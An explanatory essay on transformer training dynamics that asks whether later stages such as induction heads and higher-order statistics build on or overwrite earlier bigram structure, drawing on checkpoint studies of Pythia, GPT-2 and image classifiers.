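# Whether later developmental stages in transformers build on earlier structure or overwrite it

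## What it means to build on or overwrite earlier structure

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Training adjusts a transformer's weights in many small steps, and its behaviour changes in recognisable stages. The model first predicts from word frequencies and adjacent pairs of words, then from longer phrases, and after that by copying patterns that have already occurred in its input. Researchers follow this process through checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at single points in training. Checkpoints make it fairly easy to date a stage, but it is harder to find out what happens to the weights behind that stage once the next one begins. The weights used to predict from adjacent pairs, for example, may still be intact and in use, or later training may have overwritten them.

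### From tokens to predictions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The next-token loss at a position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows, and training lowers the average loss over many positions. A model that gives the right token a probability of 27% has a loss of about 1.3 nats at that position (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms).

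Each token enters the network as a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each position separately, and in a standard transformer they hold about two thirds of the parameters. The unembedding matrix converts the final state of the stream into logits.

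Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the logits are therefore a sum of terms, one for each path through the network, apart from a rescaling step. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The paper reports hints of such removal in some heads and MLP neurons, whose weights seem to write back the negative of what they read. A new component can therefore change the output without changing an old one, and an old component can keep writing but have no effect because a later layer removes what it writes.

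### N-grams and the induction circuit

An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram predictor predicts the next token from the previous n−1. A unigram predictor uses only how common each token is. A bigram predictor uses the current token, and a trigram predictor uses the last two.

Bigram prediction is about the simplest useful thing a transformer can do. A model with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, has only the current token to predict from, so the best it can do is approximate a table of bigram log-probabilities. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that every larger transformer also has this direct path from embedding to unembedding. There it often seems to cover pairs that no general rule of grammar predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The models they analyzed had at most two layers and no MLPs. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) studied three ordinary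 trained models of up to a billion parameters and found that the embeddings alone reproduce bigram predictions rather poorly (correlations between 0.31 and 0.68), so the weights inside the layers have to contribute as well.

A bigram predictor is in effect a fixed table, whereas an induction circuit implements a rule that works for any tokens A and B: after a text of the form A B … A, predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that this circuit accounts for much of in-context learning, the use of patterns in the input to improve predictions without changing the weights. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. At B's position, a previous-token head attends one step back and copies information about A into the residual stream, so that the position encodes both B and the fact that A came before it. When A appears again,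 the induction head in the later layer compares a query made from the current token with a key at each earlier position. Because the keys contain what the previous-token head wrote, the best match is at B, one step after the first A, and the induction head copies B to the output by raising its logit.

A first-layer head in a standard transformer cannot perform induction by itself, because its key at each position depends only on the token there and has no information about the previous token. How the two heads form during training is a separate question, but in the finished circuit the induction head depends on previous-token heads, since without any of them it would have nothing to match.

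The rule can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model became much better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

### Four outcomes, and what counts as building on

Suppose a structure did an identifiable job at one checkpoint. At a later checkpoint, it is *retained* if it still does that job, and *repurposed* if the same components now serve a different computation. It is *unused* if the earlier function can still be recovered from the weights but no longer affects the output. It is *erased* if the weights have changed so much that the function cannot be recovered, which in practice means that no method tried so far has recovered it. Different weights within a large structure can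 fall into different categories.

A later stage builds on an earlier one only if it depends on the earlier structure, either to form or to operate. Whether the earlier structure survives doesn't settle this. Retained structure can exist alongside a later mechanism that never depended on it, and erased structure may have been necessary for the later mechanism to form before that mechanism replaced it. The order of the stages is also weak evidence, since models tend to learn easy patterns before hard ones even when the two are unrelated.

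An experiment by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, suggests that a layer's role can shift during training. They trained a small two-layer, attention-only transformer to label images from examples in its input, which it learned to do with induction heads. They then cut the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output, leaving the input to the second-layer heads unchanged. At the end of training, the cut reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. At earlier checkpoints, the first-layer heads had lowered the loss directly, perhaps through simple rules that predict the next token from the current token and one earlier token. By the end, the layer contributed through the induction heads that read from it. This looks like repurposing, but the test treats the layer as a whole, so it does not establish that any one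 head changed roles.

### A worked example: the word after "York"

In a simplified example, a model's input ends in "York" and the only possible continuations are "City" and "Times". A bigram term in the model gives them logits of 2 and 1. The probability of "City" is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, and the probability of "Times" is 27%.

Later in training, a component forms that adds 3 to the logit of "Times" when the word "newspaper" appears earlier in the text. In such a text the logits are now 2 and 4, and the probabilities are 12% and 88%. The bigram term still contributes exactly 2 and 1, but anyone who compared the output with a bigram table would see that they no longer match, and might wrongly conclude that training had overwritten the old predictor.

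In a second model, training really has erased the bigram term, and a later component has learned to supply both numbers itself. After "York", it writes 2 and 1 when "newspaper" is absent, and 2 and 4 when it is present. The two models give the same probabilities in both kinds of text and differ only in where the numbers come from, so no amount of prompting will tell them apart.

Intervening inside the network distinguishes the two models. Deleting the weights that once held the bigram term leaves the first model with logits of 0 and 3 in the newspaper text, or probabilities of about 5% and 95%. In text without "newspaper", it loses its preference for "City" entirely. The second model's predictions do not change.

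The remaining outcomes are consistent with the same numbers. The bigram weights would be unused if they still wrote 2 and 1 but a later layer read that contribution and cancelled it by writing its negative, while some other component supplied the final logits. They would be repurposed if they now wrote a general signal that the text is about a place, which later layers used for other computations.

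The "newspaper" component in the first model does not build on the bigram term in its operation, since it adds 3 whether or not the term is there. It is less clear whether it built on the term as it formed. Because the bigram term already favoured "City", the component needed a boost of 3 to reach 88%, whereas 2 would have been enough from a level start. The bigram term therefore affected the component's size, but we cannot tell from the finished weights whether the component would have formed without it.

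### The tests

Five kinds of test recur in this literature. I list them roughly from weakest to strongest, though the last provides strong evidence about formation and little about survival.

Behavioural probes compare a model's outputs with those of a simple predictor. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, scored a two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters by the cross-entropy between its predictions and the bigram frequencies of its training text. The score was lowest at around step 900, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. This dates the bigram stage well but, as the "York" example shows, it cannot show what happened to the bigram machinery afterwards. Behavioural probes can also miss structure as it forms. In the same model, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read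 from and write to a shared part of the residual stream before Hoogland and colleagues could measure any change in outputs or attention patterns.

A subnetwork search tests whether some subset of the weights can perform an earlier function alone. Chang and Bergen froze a model's weights and gave each one, outside the embeddings and normalisation layers, an adjustable switch between 0 and 1. They trained the switches so that the weights left on would reproduce bigram predictions with all the others at zero, and added a penalty to keep the number left on small. A subnetwork that passes is *sufficient* for the function. But the search is itself a kind of training, and it can assemble a function from weights that never performed it. In Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the best subnetwork's token-by-token losses correlated with those of a bigram model at 0.987. When Chang and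 Bergen kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings but randomised everything else, a search with no size penalty still reached 0.986. The same search reached 0.896 when the whole model was at its random starting point.

A successful search for a subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that the layers themselves have kept anything, and no evidence that the full model uses it. Chang and Bergen do not claim that their models make hidden bigram predictions, and they use further tests, including ablation, to argue that the subnetworks are important. The same caution applies to a popular method for reading predictions from intermediate layers, which is to train a linear map from a layer's activations to the output. In Pythia 1B, such a map reached a bigram correlation of 0.936 from the input embeddings alone, before any layer had run.

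Ablation tests whether a component of a trained model is necessary by removing or disabling it and measuring the damage. This is closer to the question here, because removing unused structure should make no difference. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads and called them by far their strongest evidence for the cases they covered. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They had no ablations for their largest models. In 2025, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Crosbie and Shutova, partly filled that gap with ablations of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which have about 8 and 20 billion parameters. Removing even a small share of the induction heads cut performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%, close to the level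 of guessing.

Ablation can mislead whether or not removing a component causes damage. Singh and colleagues found that their network kept around 98% accuracy without its strongest induction head, because the weaker heads together compensated. Accuracy was also around 98% when that head was the only one left in the second layer. Removing heads one at a time would therefore have suggested that hardly any of them mattered. When removal does cause damage, it shows that the component matters now, but not whether the component was retained or repurposed. When Chang and Bergen removed a bigram subnetwork, the model's text collapsed into repetitions of a single frequent token. That failure is far broader than a loss of bigram knowledge, and it doesn't establish what the weights were doing in the full model.

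Exchanging layers between checkpoints tests whether early and late parts of a model still fit together. For example, a researcher can put the first layer from an early checkpoint beneath the later layers of the finished model. If the hybrid works, the early layer already supplied what the later layers need, and further training didn't change it in a way that matters to them. The test suits cases like the one in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), where one strategy appears and then gives way to another that it both competes and cooperates with. Failure is harder to interpret because two checkpoints could compute the same function in different coordinates, and then their layers would not fit together. Elhage and colleagues noted that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves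 the model's behavior unchanged.

All of these tests examine weights that training has already produced. On how a structure came about, Singh and colleagues point out, checkpoint analysis yields only correlational evidence. To learn whether a later stage needed an earlier one in order to form, one has to change the early stage and train again. Olsson and colleagues did a version of this by building part of the induction circuit into the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key before it,

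k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

where α is a trainable number and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. Induction then no longer requires a separate previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop much in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Singh and colleagues intervened more narrowly, by holding chosen activations fixed throughout training. A perfect previous-token attention pattern, supplied from the start, left the sudden drop in loss about as long as before. When they supplied the copied information as well, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

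Results like these are the best available evidence that one structure depends on another forming first. They still need careful interpretation, because an intervention may alter more than its target, and a model prevented from going through its usual early stage may reach the later one by an unusual route. They also don't show what happens to the early structure after the later one forms, so a full answer for any one case also needs an ablation or a layer exchange.

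## Simple statistics learned first, in image classifiers and Pythia

Language models learn pairs of words before longer patterns, and image classifiers learn in much the same order. They first separate classes by the average values of pixels and by how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later by patterns that involve many pixels at once. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) named this tendency the distributional simplicity bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. The order of a statistic is the number of inputs it combines, so the mean brightness of one pixel is a first-order statistic and the covariance of two pixels is a second-order one.

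Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an 18-layer network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, and trained copies with the same initial weights on three imitations of the dataset. The crudest imitation drew each class's images from a Gaussian distribution that matched the class's mean and covariance but nothing else about it. The other two came from image generators and captured more of the higher-order structure. On real photographs, the copy trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as the original network for about the first 50 training steps. The copies trained on the better imitations kept pace for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So means and covariances were enough to reach the accuracy that the original network had in its first 50 steps.

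Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough to follow in the weights, a single neuron that separates two classes with a weighted sum of its inputs. Early in training, its weight vector points along m, the difference between the two class means. It then turns towards C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes, which gives less weight to directions in which each class varies widely. After that, fourth-order statistics push the boundary closer to the best possible one. The neuron still computes a weighted sum, but its weights come to reflect more complex statistics of the data.

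This neuron has only one weight vector, so each solution replaces the previous one. The new weights, C⁻¹m, still depend on the difference in means, but nobody could recover that difference from them without going back to the data. By the definitions used here, the first classifier is erased, even though the second developed from it in small steps. A transformer has far more weights and could keep both.

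### Why low orders should come first

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, turned the experiment around. They trained networks on real data and tested them, checkpoint by checkpoint, on synthetic data that contained only low-order statistics. Their reason for expecting the bias starts from a Taylor expansion of the loss. For a single input x with mean μ, the expected loss is

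E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + (1/6) L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

The mean of the data enters through μ, the variance through the next term, and the skew through the one after that. With many inputs, the second-order terms contain the covariance of each pair of inputs, and the third-order terms contain averages over each triple. Each term multiplies a moment of the data, which training cannot change, by a derivative of the loss, which depends on the weights.

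At the start of training, the high-order terms should be small. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, a product of many inputs tends to be smaller than a product of a few. The number of combinations grows with the order and roughly cancels this effect, but the factorials in the denominators (2, 6, 24 and so on) still shrink the high-order terms. Training then brings the derivatives into line with the moments, and Belrose and colleagues suppose that the terms become important roughly in order. This is a heuristic, not a proof. They assume a smooth loss whose higher derivatives are well behaved at initialisation. Networks that use the common ReLU activation are not smooth, although smooth functions can approximate them closely.

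Belrose and colleagues extended the argument to text by proving that n-gram frequencies are moments. Suppose the vocabulary is just "apple" and "pear", and each token is written as two digits, (1,0) for "apple" and (0,1) for "pear". The text "apple apple pear" becomes 1,0,1,0,0,1. The product of the digit that marks "pear" in position 1 and the digit that marks "apple" in position 3 is 1 if the text has both tokens in those positions and 0 otherwise, so its average over many texts is the probability of finding both. The same holds for any product of digits, so the moments of the encoded text are exactly the probabilities of finding certain tokens at certain positions.

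For example, suppose half of all texts are "apple apple pear" and the other half are "pear pear apple". Each word fills each position half the time, so the first-order moments are uninformative. The second-order moment for "pear" in position 1 and "apple" in position 3 is 1/2, but it would be 1/4 if the positions were independent. A second theorem states that if two kinds of text agree in these statistics up to order k, then the embedded vectors that the network receives also agree in their moments up to order k.

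The word "n-gram" usually means a run of adjacent tokens, but the theorem's n-grams also include tokens with gaps between them, such as the pair at positions 1 and 3. Belrose and colleagues left such gapped pairs out of their experiments because of memory and storage constraints. Their language results therefore cover only adjacent tokens, which are a small part of the second-order statistics in the theorem.

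### Grafting and deleting statistics in images

A model that uses only low-order statistics should treat an example of class A as a B if an experimenter grafts the low-order statistics of class B onto it. The model should also do no worse if the experimenter deletes the higher-order statistics.

For grafting, Belrose and colleagues moved each image as little as possible while giving its class the mean and covariance of another class. With one pixel, this amounts to

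T(x) = (σ_B / σ_A)(x − m_A) + m_B

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each class. The version for whole images replaces the ratio with a matrix. For deletion, they generated images that match a class in mean and covariance and are otherwise as random as possible.

They trained modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 2^16 steps (65,536) and counted an edited image as correct if the classifier assigned it to the target class, the one whose statistics the image had been given. A classifier that ignored the edit would name the original class and score well below the 10% expected from guessing. After 2^10 steps, ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network trained in five sizes, assigned over 40% of the images with edited means and covariances to the target class. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on random images that matched only a class's first-order statistics than on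 images that matched its second-order statistics. On some datasets, networks early in training did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones.

By the end of training, much of this sensitivity was gone, and accuracy on the synthetic images often fell below 10%. The decline was slight on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, two simple sets of greyscale images, probably because samples generated from their means and covariances alone look realistic.

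The loss of sensitivity does not show that the networks had erased their low-order detectors. A photograph of an aeroplane given the colour statistics of a frog still has the outline of an aeroplane. Once a network can use outlines, they may outweigh the colours even if it responds to colour exactly as before. The deletion test removes that competing evidence, but its images have a random texture that no photograph has, and a mature network may respond to that texture. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that early structure can outlast its usefulness. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe work which found that neurons responding to a single output class were remnants of early training and harmed the finished network's performance.

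### Pythia on synthetic text

The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and come with checkpoints from throughout training. Belrose and colleagues counted the unigrams and bigrams in Pythia's training text and sampled sequences of 2,049 tokens from each set of counts. In the bigram text, each token plausibly follows the one before it, but longer stretches make no sense. This text is the language equivalent of the deletion test, because everything beyond adjacent pairs is as random as the bigram counts allow.

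The lowest possible average loss, which a model would reach if it knew the table exactly, is 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text and 2.04 on the bigram text. In all the models, the loss on both first fell steeply to a trough between steps 64 and 256, reaching it earlier on unigram text. It then rose less steeply until about step 1,024. This matches the image classifiers, but the loss then fell again, eventually below the first trough. On trigram text the loss only levelled off at about the time of the rise, and on 4-gram text it didn't rise either. Changing the random seed made very little difference, and a longer learning-rate warm-up, tested on custom 14M and 70M models, had no consistent effect on the shape of the curves.

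Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning. After several hundred tokens of bigram text, a model can adjust to it, for instance by relying less on tokens before the last one. If this explains the fall, the loss should be lower at later positions in a sequence. They measured the loss at each position in six checkpoints of the 12B model. Early in training it was the same at every position, and later in training it declined along the sequence.

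The timing fits in-context learning better on unigram text than on bigram text. On unigram text, the loss declined somewhat along the sequence by step 1,000, about when the overall loss began its second fall. On bigram text, this decline appeared only after step 8,000, well after the second fall had begun. The dates are rough because there were only six checkpoints, but in-context learning may not explain the start of the second fall on bigram text. Belrose and colleagues call their evidence correlational. Researchers have since studied this kind of in-context learning directly by training transformers on Markov chains whose transition probabilities the model has to infer from its input.

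### The same phases on natural text

Synthetic text is unlike anything a model trains on, but n-gram stages also appear in ordinary text. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model five times and saved 222 checkpoints from each run. After 100 steps, 99.8% of generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models mostly wrote coherent sentences. Their loss on individual tokens in held-out text was most similar to a unigram model's at around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order.

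Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger comparison, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters and GPT-2 models trained on a different corpus. They also trained models of 130 to 169 million parameters on the same text in the same order, using a Pythia-style transformer and two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In every case, the models' log-probabilities correlated most closely first with unigram log-probabilities and then with those of longer n-grams, up to n = 5. From step 80 on, the three architectures' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or above.

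Part of this pattern could arise because n-gram tables overlap, since a word that is common overall also tends to be common after any given word. To separate these effects, Michaelov and colleagues predicted each model's log-probabilities from unigram probability, 5-gram probability and a measure of how similar a word's meaning is to its context. The weight on unigram probability rose first, then fell as the weight on 5-gram probability rose. At the unigram peak, the three predictors together explained 86 to 98% of the variance, and after the earliest steps they always explained at least half, even in the largest models. The unigram weight never fell to zero, so late in training the models still gave common words more probability than 5-gram probability alone would predict. This is consistent with the bigram subnetworks that Chang and Bergen found in fully trained models.

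The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them before the larger. The evidence on Mamba and RWKV comes only from small models trained on about 2 billion tokens.

### Catastrophic forgetting or wider context

Late in training, the smaller Pythia models' loss on synthetic n-gram text began to rise again, while the larger models' loss stayed low. Belrose and colleagues speculated that this was a form of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an earlier skill as it learns new ones. They suggested that all the models learn n-gram statistics early, that more sophisticated features later eclipse these statistics, and that only large models have the capacity to keep both.

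Loss on n-gram text can rise without any forgetting. In the earlier "York" example, the bigram term gave "City" 73% and "Times" 27%, and a later component raised "Times" to 88% in texts that mention a newspaper. In bigram text, "newspaper" may appear by chance, but "City" will still follow "York" 73% of the time. In that case, the bigram term alone has an average loss of 0.58 nats on the word after "York", the lowest possible. Adding the later component raises the loss to 1.59 nats, although the bigram term has not changed. The loss rises because the model now uses wider context, which is misleading in this text.

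Pythia 12B behaves this way. At the later checkpoints, its loss on synthetic n-gram text increases over the first few tokens of each sequence before in-context learning brings it down. Belrose and colleagues explain that the first token of a unigram sequence looks like real text, as do the first two tokens of a bigram sequence. A model that had lost its bigram knowledge would do badly from the second token on. A loss that increases as context accumulates suggests that the extra tokens make the model's predictions worse.

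The second fall in loss is also hard to explain if the larger models had erased their bigram statistics. A sample of 2,049 tokens contains only a tiny fraction of the bigram statistics for a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a model can hardly reconstruct them from its input. To reach a lower loss than at the first trough, it must still store them in some form, though perhaps not in the weights that held them at step 256.

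Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, used synthetic text that was closer to real text and found no such rise. To make it, they built models whose depth limits how many tokens can interact in a prediction (three tokens with two layers, nine with four, 33 with six), and had each model repeatedly resample the words of real passages. They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in masked words in simple children's stories and tested it on the synthetic text. Its loss on text from the three-token model barely changed after 10,000 steps, while its loss on text from the 33-token model was still falling at 100,000. A two-layer model that predicted the next token showed the same pattern. Rende and colleagues caution that their samples may retain some correlations from the original passages. These correlations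 would make wider context less misleading, which may be why the loss on low-order text did not rise as Pythia's did.

Michaelov and colleagues found that on natural text, small models stayed closer to unigram and bigram predictions, while large ones moved further away. This is also evidence against the simplest version of the forgetting hypothesis, in which small models lose their n-gram statistics and large ones keep them, because that loss should leave the small models' predictions further from the n-gram tables. As in the "York" example, the outputs do not establish what the weights contain, but they show that small models still predicted in line with low-order statistics.

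Chang and colleagues measured how far the loss on each token rose again after falling. They called this "forgetting", but also noted that a model can give one token less probability while describing the language better overall. Tokens with high 5-gram probability were less prone to such rises. Late in training, models therefore seem to lose or revise mostly what they learned about rarer continuations, while common n-grams stay comparatively stable.

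None of this explains why the loss of the small models rises late. They may have lost some of the n-gram statistics they had learned, they may have come to rely on wider context without learning to discount it in nonsense text, or their ability to adjust to the input may have weakened. Measuring the loss at each token position could help distinguish these explanations. Lost bigram statistics would raise the loss from the second token on, misleading context would raise it only after the second token, and weaker in-context learning would raise it mainly far into the sequence. Belrose and colleagues measured this only for the 12B model. Small models are unusual late in training in another way. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott reports that Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models trained from different random seeds. The models' predictions converged early, diverged, and then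 slowly converged again, but the second convergence was weaker or slower in the smaller models.

### Whether higher orders depend on lower ones

Chang and colleagues argue that some later learning depends on earlier learning. The loss on particular tokens often changes suddenly, and at similar points in all five runs, although each run had a different random start and shuffled the data differently. The model sees the same kind of data at that point as at step 0, so it must have reached a state that made the change possible. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify an earlier skill that the change required, or show that there was one. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may largely determine the phases, since three different architectures go through them. That would explain the shared order even if no stage depended on another.

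Stronger evidence of dependence comes from the special attention models that Rende and colleagues used to make their synthetic text. They trained a three-layer version on artificial sequences in which groups of four tokens interact. The loss fell in steps, pausing first at the lowest value achievable with interactions between pairs of tokens, then at the lowest achievable with triples. The last layer's weights changed first and captured the pairs. The middle layer's weights changed next, and the two layers together captured the triples. The first layer's weights changed only near the end.

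The equations for a simplified two-layer model show why. Let a_k be the last layer's weight on position k, and B_kl the first layer's weight from position l to position k. During training, B_kl changes at the rate

dB_kl/dt = 2 · error · a_k · x_l · Σ_j B_kj x_j

where x_l is the input at position l and error is the gap between the correct output and the prediction. If a_k is zero, nothing in row k of the first layer can change. The last layer can learn pairs without any help, because a direct connection gives it the raw input, but the first layer can learn only through weights that the last layer already has. In this model the higher-order mechanism builds on the pairwise one, both to form and to operate. The design largely guarantees this, since every higher-order term in the output passes through a_k. A standard transformer has many parallel paths and could route around its early structure.

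How much an early stage helps may also depend on the data. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found the same bias in networks that generate images by removing noise. For about the first 1,000 steps, their network did as well on Gaussian images as on real ones. After that it improved on real images, while its loss on the simpler imitations stopped falling but did not rise. They then analysed a much simpler denoiser whose d-dimensional inputs contain one pattern visible in the covariance and another visible only in fourth-order statistics. The number of examples needed to learn the covariance pattern grows in proportion to d, while the number needed for the fourth-order pattern grows at least as fast as d³. If the hidden variables behind the two patterns are correlated, however, the number needed for the fourth-order pattern also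 grows roughly in proportion to d.

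## The bigram predictor inside fully trained language models

The rise in Pythia's loss on bigram text could mean that the models had lost their bigram statistics, or only that they had come to rely on wider context. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the weights. In 2025, Chang and Bergen searched Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to a billion parameters for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions by itself.

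### Training a mask over frozen weights

Their method, continuous sparsification, is the subnetwork search described earlier, in which the model's own weights stay frozen. Each weight w_i receives a trainable number m_i, and the masked model replaces w_i with

w_i · σ(m_i / T)

where σ(m_i / T) acts as a switch between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and T is a temperature. All the m_i start at zero, so every switch starts at 0.5.

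A switch at 0.5 halves a weight without removing it, and a search that can rescale every weight could build almost anything. The method therefore divides T by 1.001 at each step, which pushes the switches towards 0 or 1. If T starts at 1, an m_i of 0.1 gives a switch value of 0.52. After 5,000 steps T is about 1/148, so the same m_i gives a value within a millionth of 1. Training usually stops after 5,000 to 10,000 steps, when few switches are still far from both 0 and 1, and rounding then turns the mask into a list of weights to keep.

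The search minimises

cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's probabilities) + λ · (average switch value)

The first term is lowest when the masked model gives every possible next token its bigram probability. The second term penalises size. With λ = 100, leaving 1% of the weights on adds 1 to the loss, and leaving 0.17% on adds 0.17. With λ = 0, about half the weights stay on, because switching most of them on or off makes little difference. Every subnetwork keeps the full embeddings, unembeddings and normalisation layers, since these have no switches.

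### What the search finds in finished models

Chang and Bergen scored each subnetwork using surprisal, the next-token loss at a single position. They computed the surprisal of each token in a text under the subnetwork and under a real bigram model, then correlated the two sets of values. A high correlation means that both models tend to assign high surprisal to the same tokens, though their probabilities can differ.

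In every model, the correlation levelled off once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, which is about 12% of the weights under the mask in Pythia 160M and about 1.2% in Pythia 1B. Much smaller subnetworks came close to that level. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of the non-embedding weights, reached a correlation of 0.959. The full model's correlation was lower, at 0.632, because it also uses the rest of the context.

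A full bigram table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, so a subnetwork of this size can't store each pair separately. The embeddings must supply much of the information, although they predict bigrams poorly without the layers. More of the selected weights are in the first MLP layer than in any other part of the network.

Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full models made them repeat a single token, which in GPT-2 large was a line break. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect, and the models still wrote fluent sentences.

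Random weights are a weak comparison, however, because the search favours weights that carry a signal from the embeddings to the output, and those may matter for nearly everything the model does. Chang and Bergen also made a stricter comparison, with what they call optimal subnetworks, which they trained in the same way but to imitate the full model instead of a bigram table. Removing an optimal subnetwork did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less, even though the optimal subnetworks were slightly larger. The two kinds also share many weights, with 38% of the bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B lying inside the optimal one, 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

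The smallest optimal subnetworks predicted more like a bigram model than like the full model they had to imitate, which makes the overlap less surprising. Bigram prediction seems to be about the best strategy available with so few weights, so the two searches had partly the same target.

The damage may go so far beyond bigram knowledge because the later layers depend on something else that these weights do. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the input embeddings and to the final activations, and measured how far each map has to rotate the vectors. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation back to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the output from 70.5 to 46 degrees. The first layer therefore changes a representation of the current token into something closer to a prediction of the next. The bigram subnetworks reproduce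 this change, though less fully in Pythia 1B, and random subnetworks mostly do not.

If the later layers need their input in this converted form, then they depend, when the model runs, on the same weights that can make bigram predictions. This would explain why removing those weights disrupts all the later computation. The measurements don't establish this dependence, though. Any subnetwork trained to turn tokens into next-token predictions has to make this conversion somewhere, and the study didn't test removing the bigram information while leaving the conversion in place.

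### Whether the search builds what it finds

The search also succeeds in Pythia 1B when the layers are random. It does almost as well as in the trained model if the trained embeddings and unembeddings are kept, and somewhat worse if they are random too.

Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their method might be too strong a probe. They reply that correlations are lower in fully random networks, that the subnetworks reproduce features of the full model's residual stream, and that removing them greatly damages the full model. The ablation is the best of these arguments, because weights picked arbitrarily would not matter so much to the full model. But it does not show that these weights were making bigram predictions before the search isolated them.

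The searches just mentioned had no size penalty, which leaves about half the weights on, and success with that much freedom is not very informative. It would be better evidence if 1.4 million trained weights could do what 1.4 million random ones could not. Chang and Bergen did search for small subnetworks in the fully random network and found lower correlations, but that network also had random embeddings. For random layers with trained embeddings, they report only the search without a penalty, so it is hard to say how much of the compact predictor comes from the trained layers and how much from the embeddings on either side of them.

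### A late peak and a slow decline

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and at 21 checkpoints of a retrained GPT-2 small. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched the bigram model best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions came closest to bigrams. In the two smaller models, the lag was more than 1,000 steps. Bigram predictions therefore kept getting easier to extract from the model while its outputs moved away from them. This is what we would expect if new components added to the output without displacing the old ones, as in the first model of the "York" example.

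After the peak, the predictor became less compact. In Pythia 1B, the best correlation achievable with 500,000 weights fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training (step 143,000), so the share of variance explained (the squared correlation) fell from 90% to 84%. Both correlations are estimates from a curve fitted through subnetworks of different sizes, so a difference this small is somewhat uncertain. The subnetworks also spread out, and by the end of training 18% of the selected weights were in attention layers. Some of these were in the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to and which a bigram predictor shouldn't need.

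Chang and Bergen suggest that some of the weights were "partially exapted" for finer predictions, a term from biology for a trait that evolved for one purpose and took on another. Suppose a neuron in the first layer favours "City" over "Times" after "York" by exactly the right amount. Later in training it starts to favour "City" too strongly, because another component now subtracts the excess and can subtract more when the text is about a newspaper. The full model predicts better than before, but the neuron alone no longer gives the right bigram probabilities. Since a mask can only keep or drop a weight, the search has to include part of the second component to get them right, so the subnetwork grows even though the bigram information is still there.

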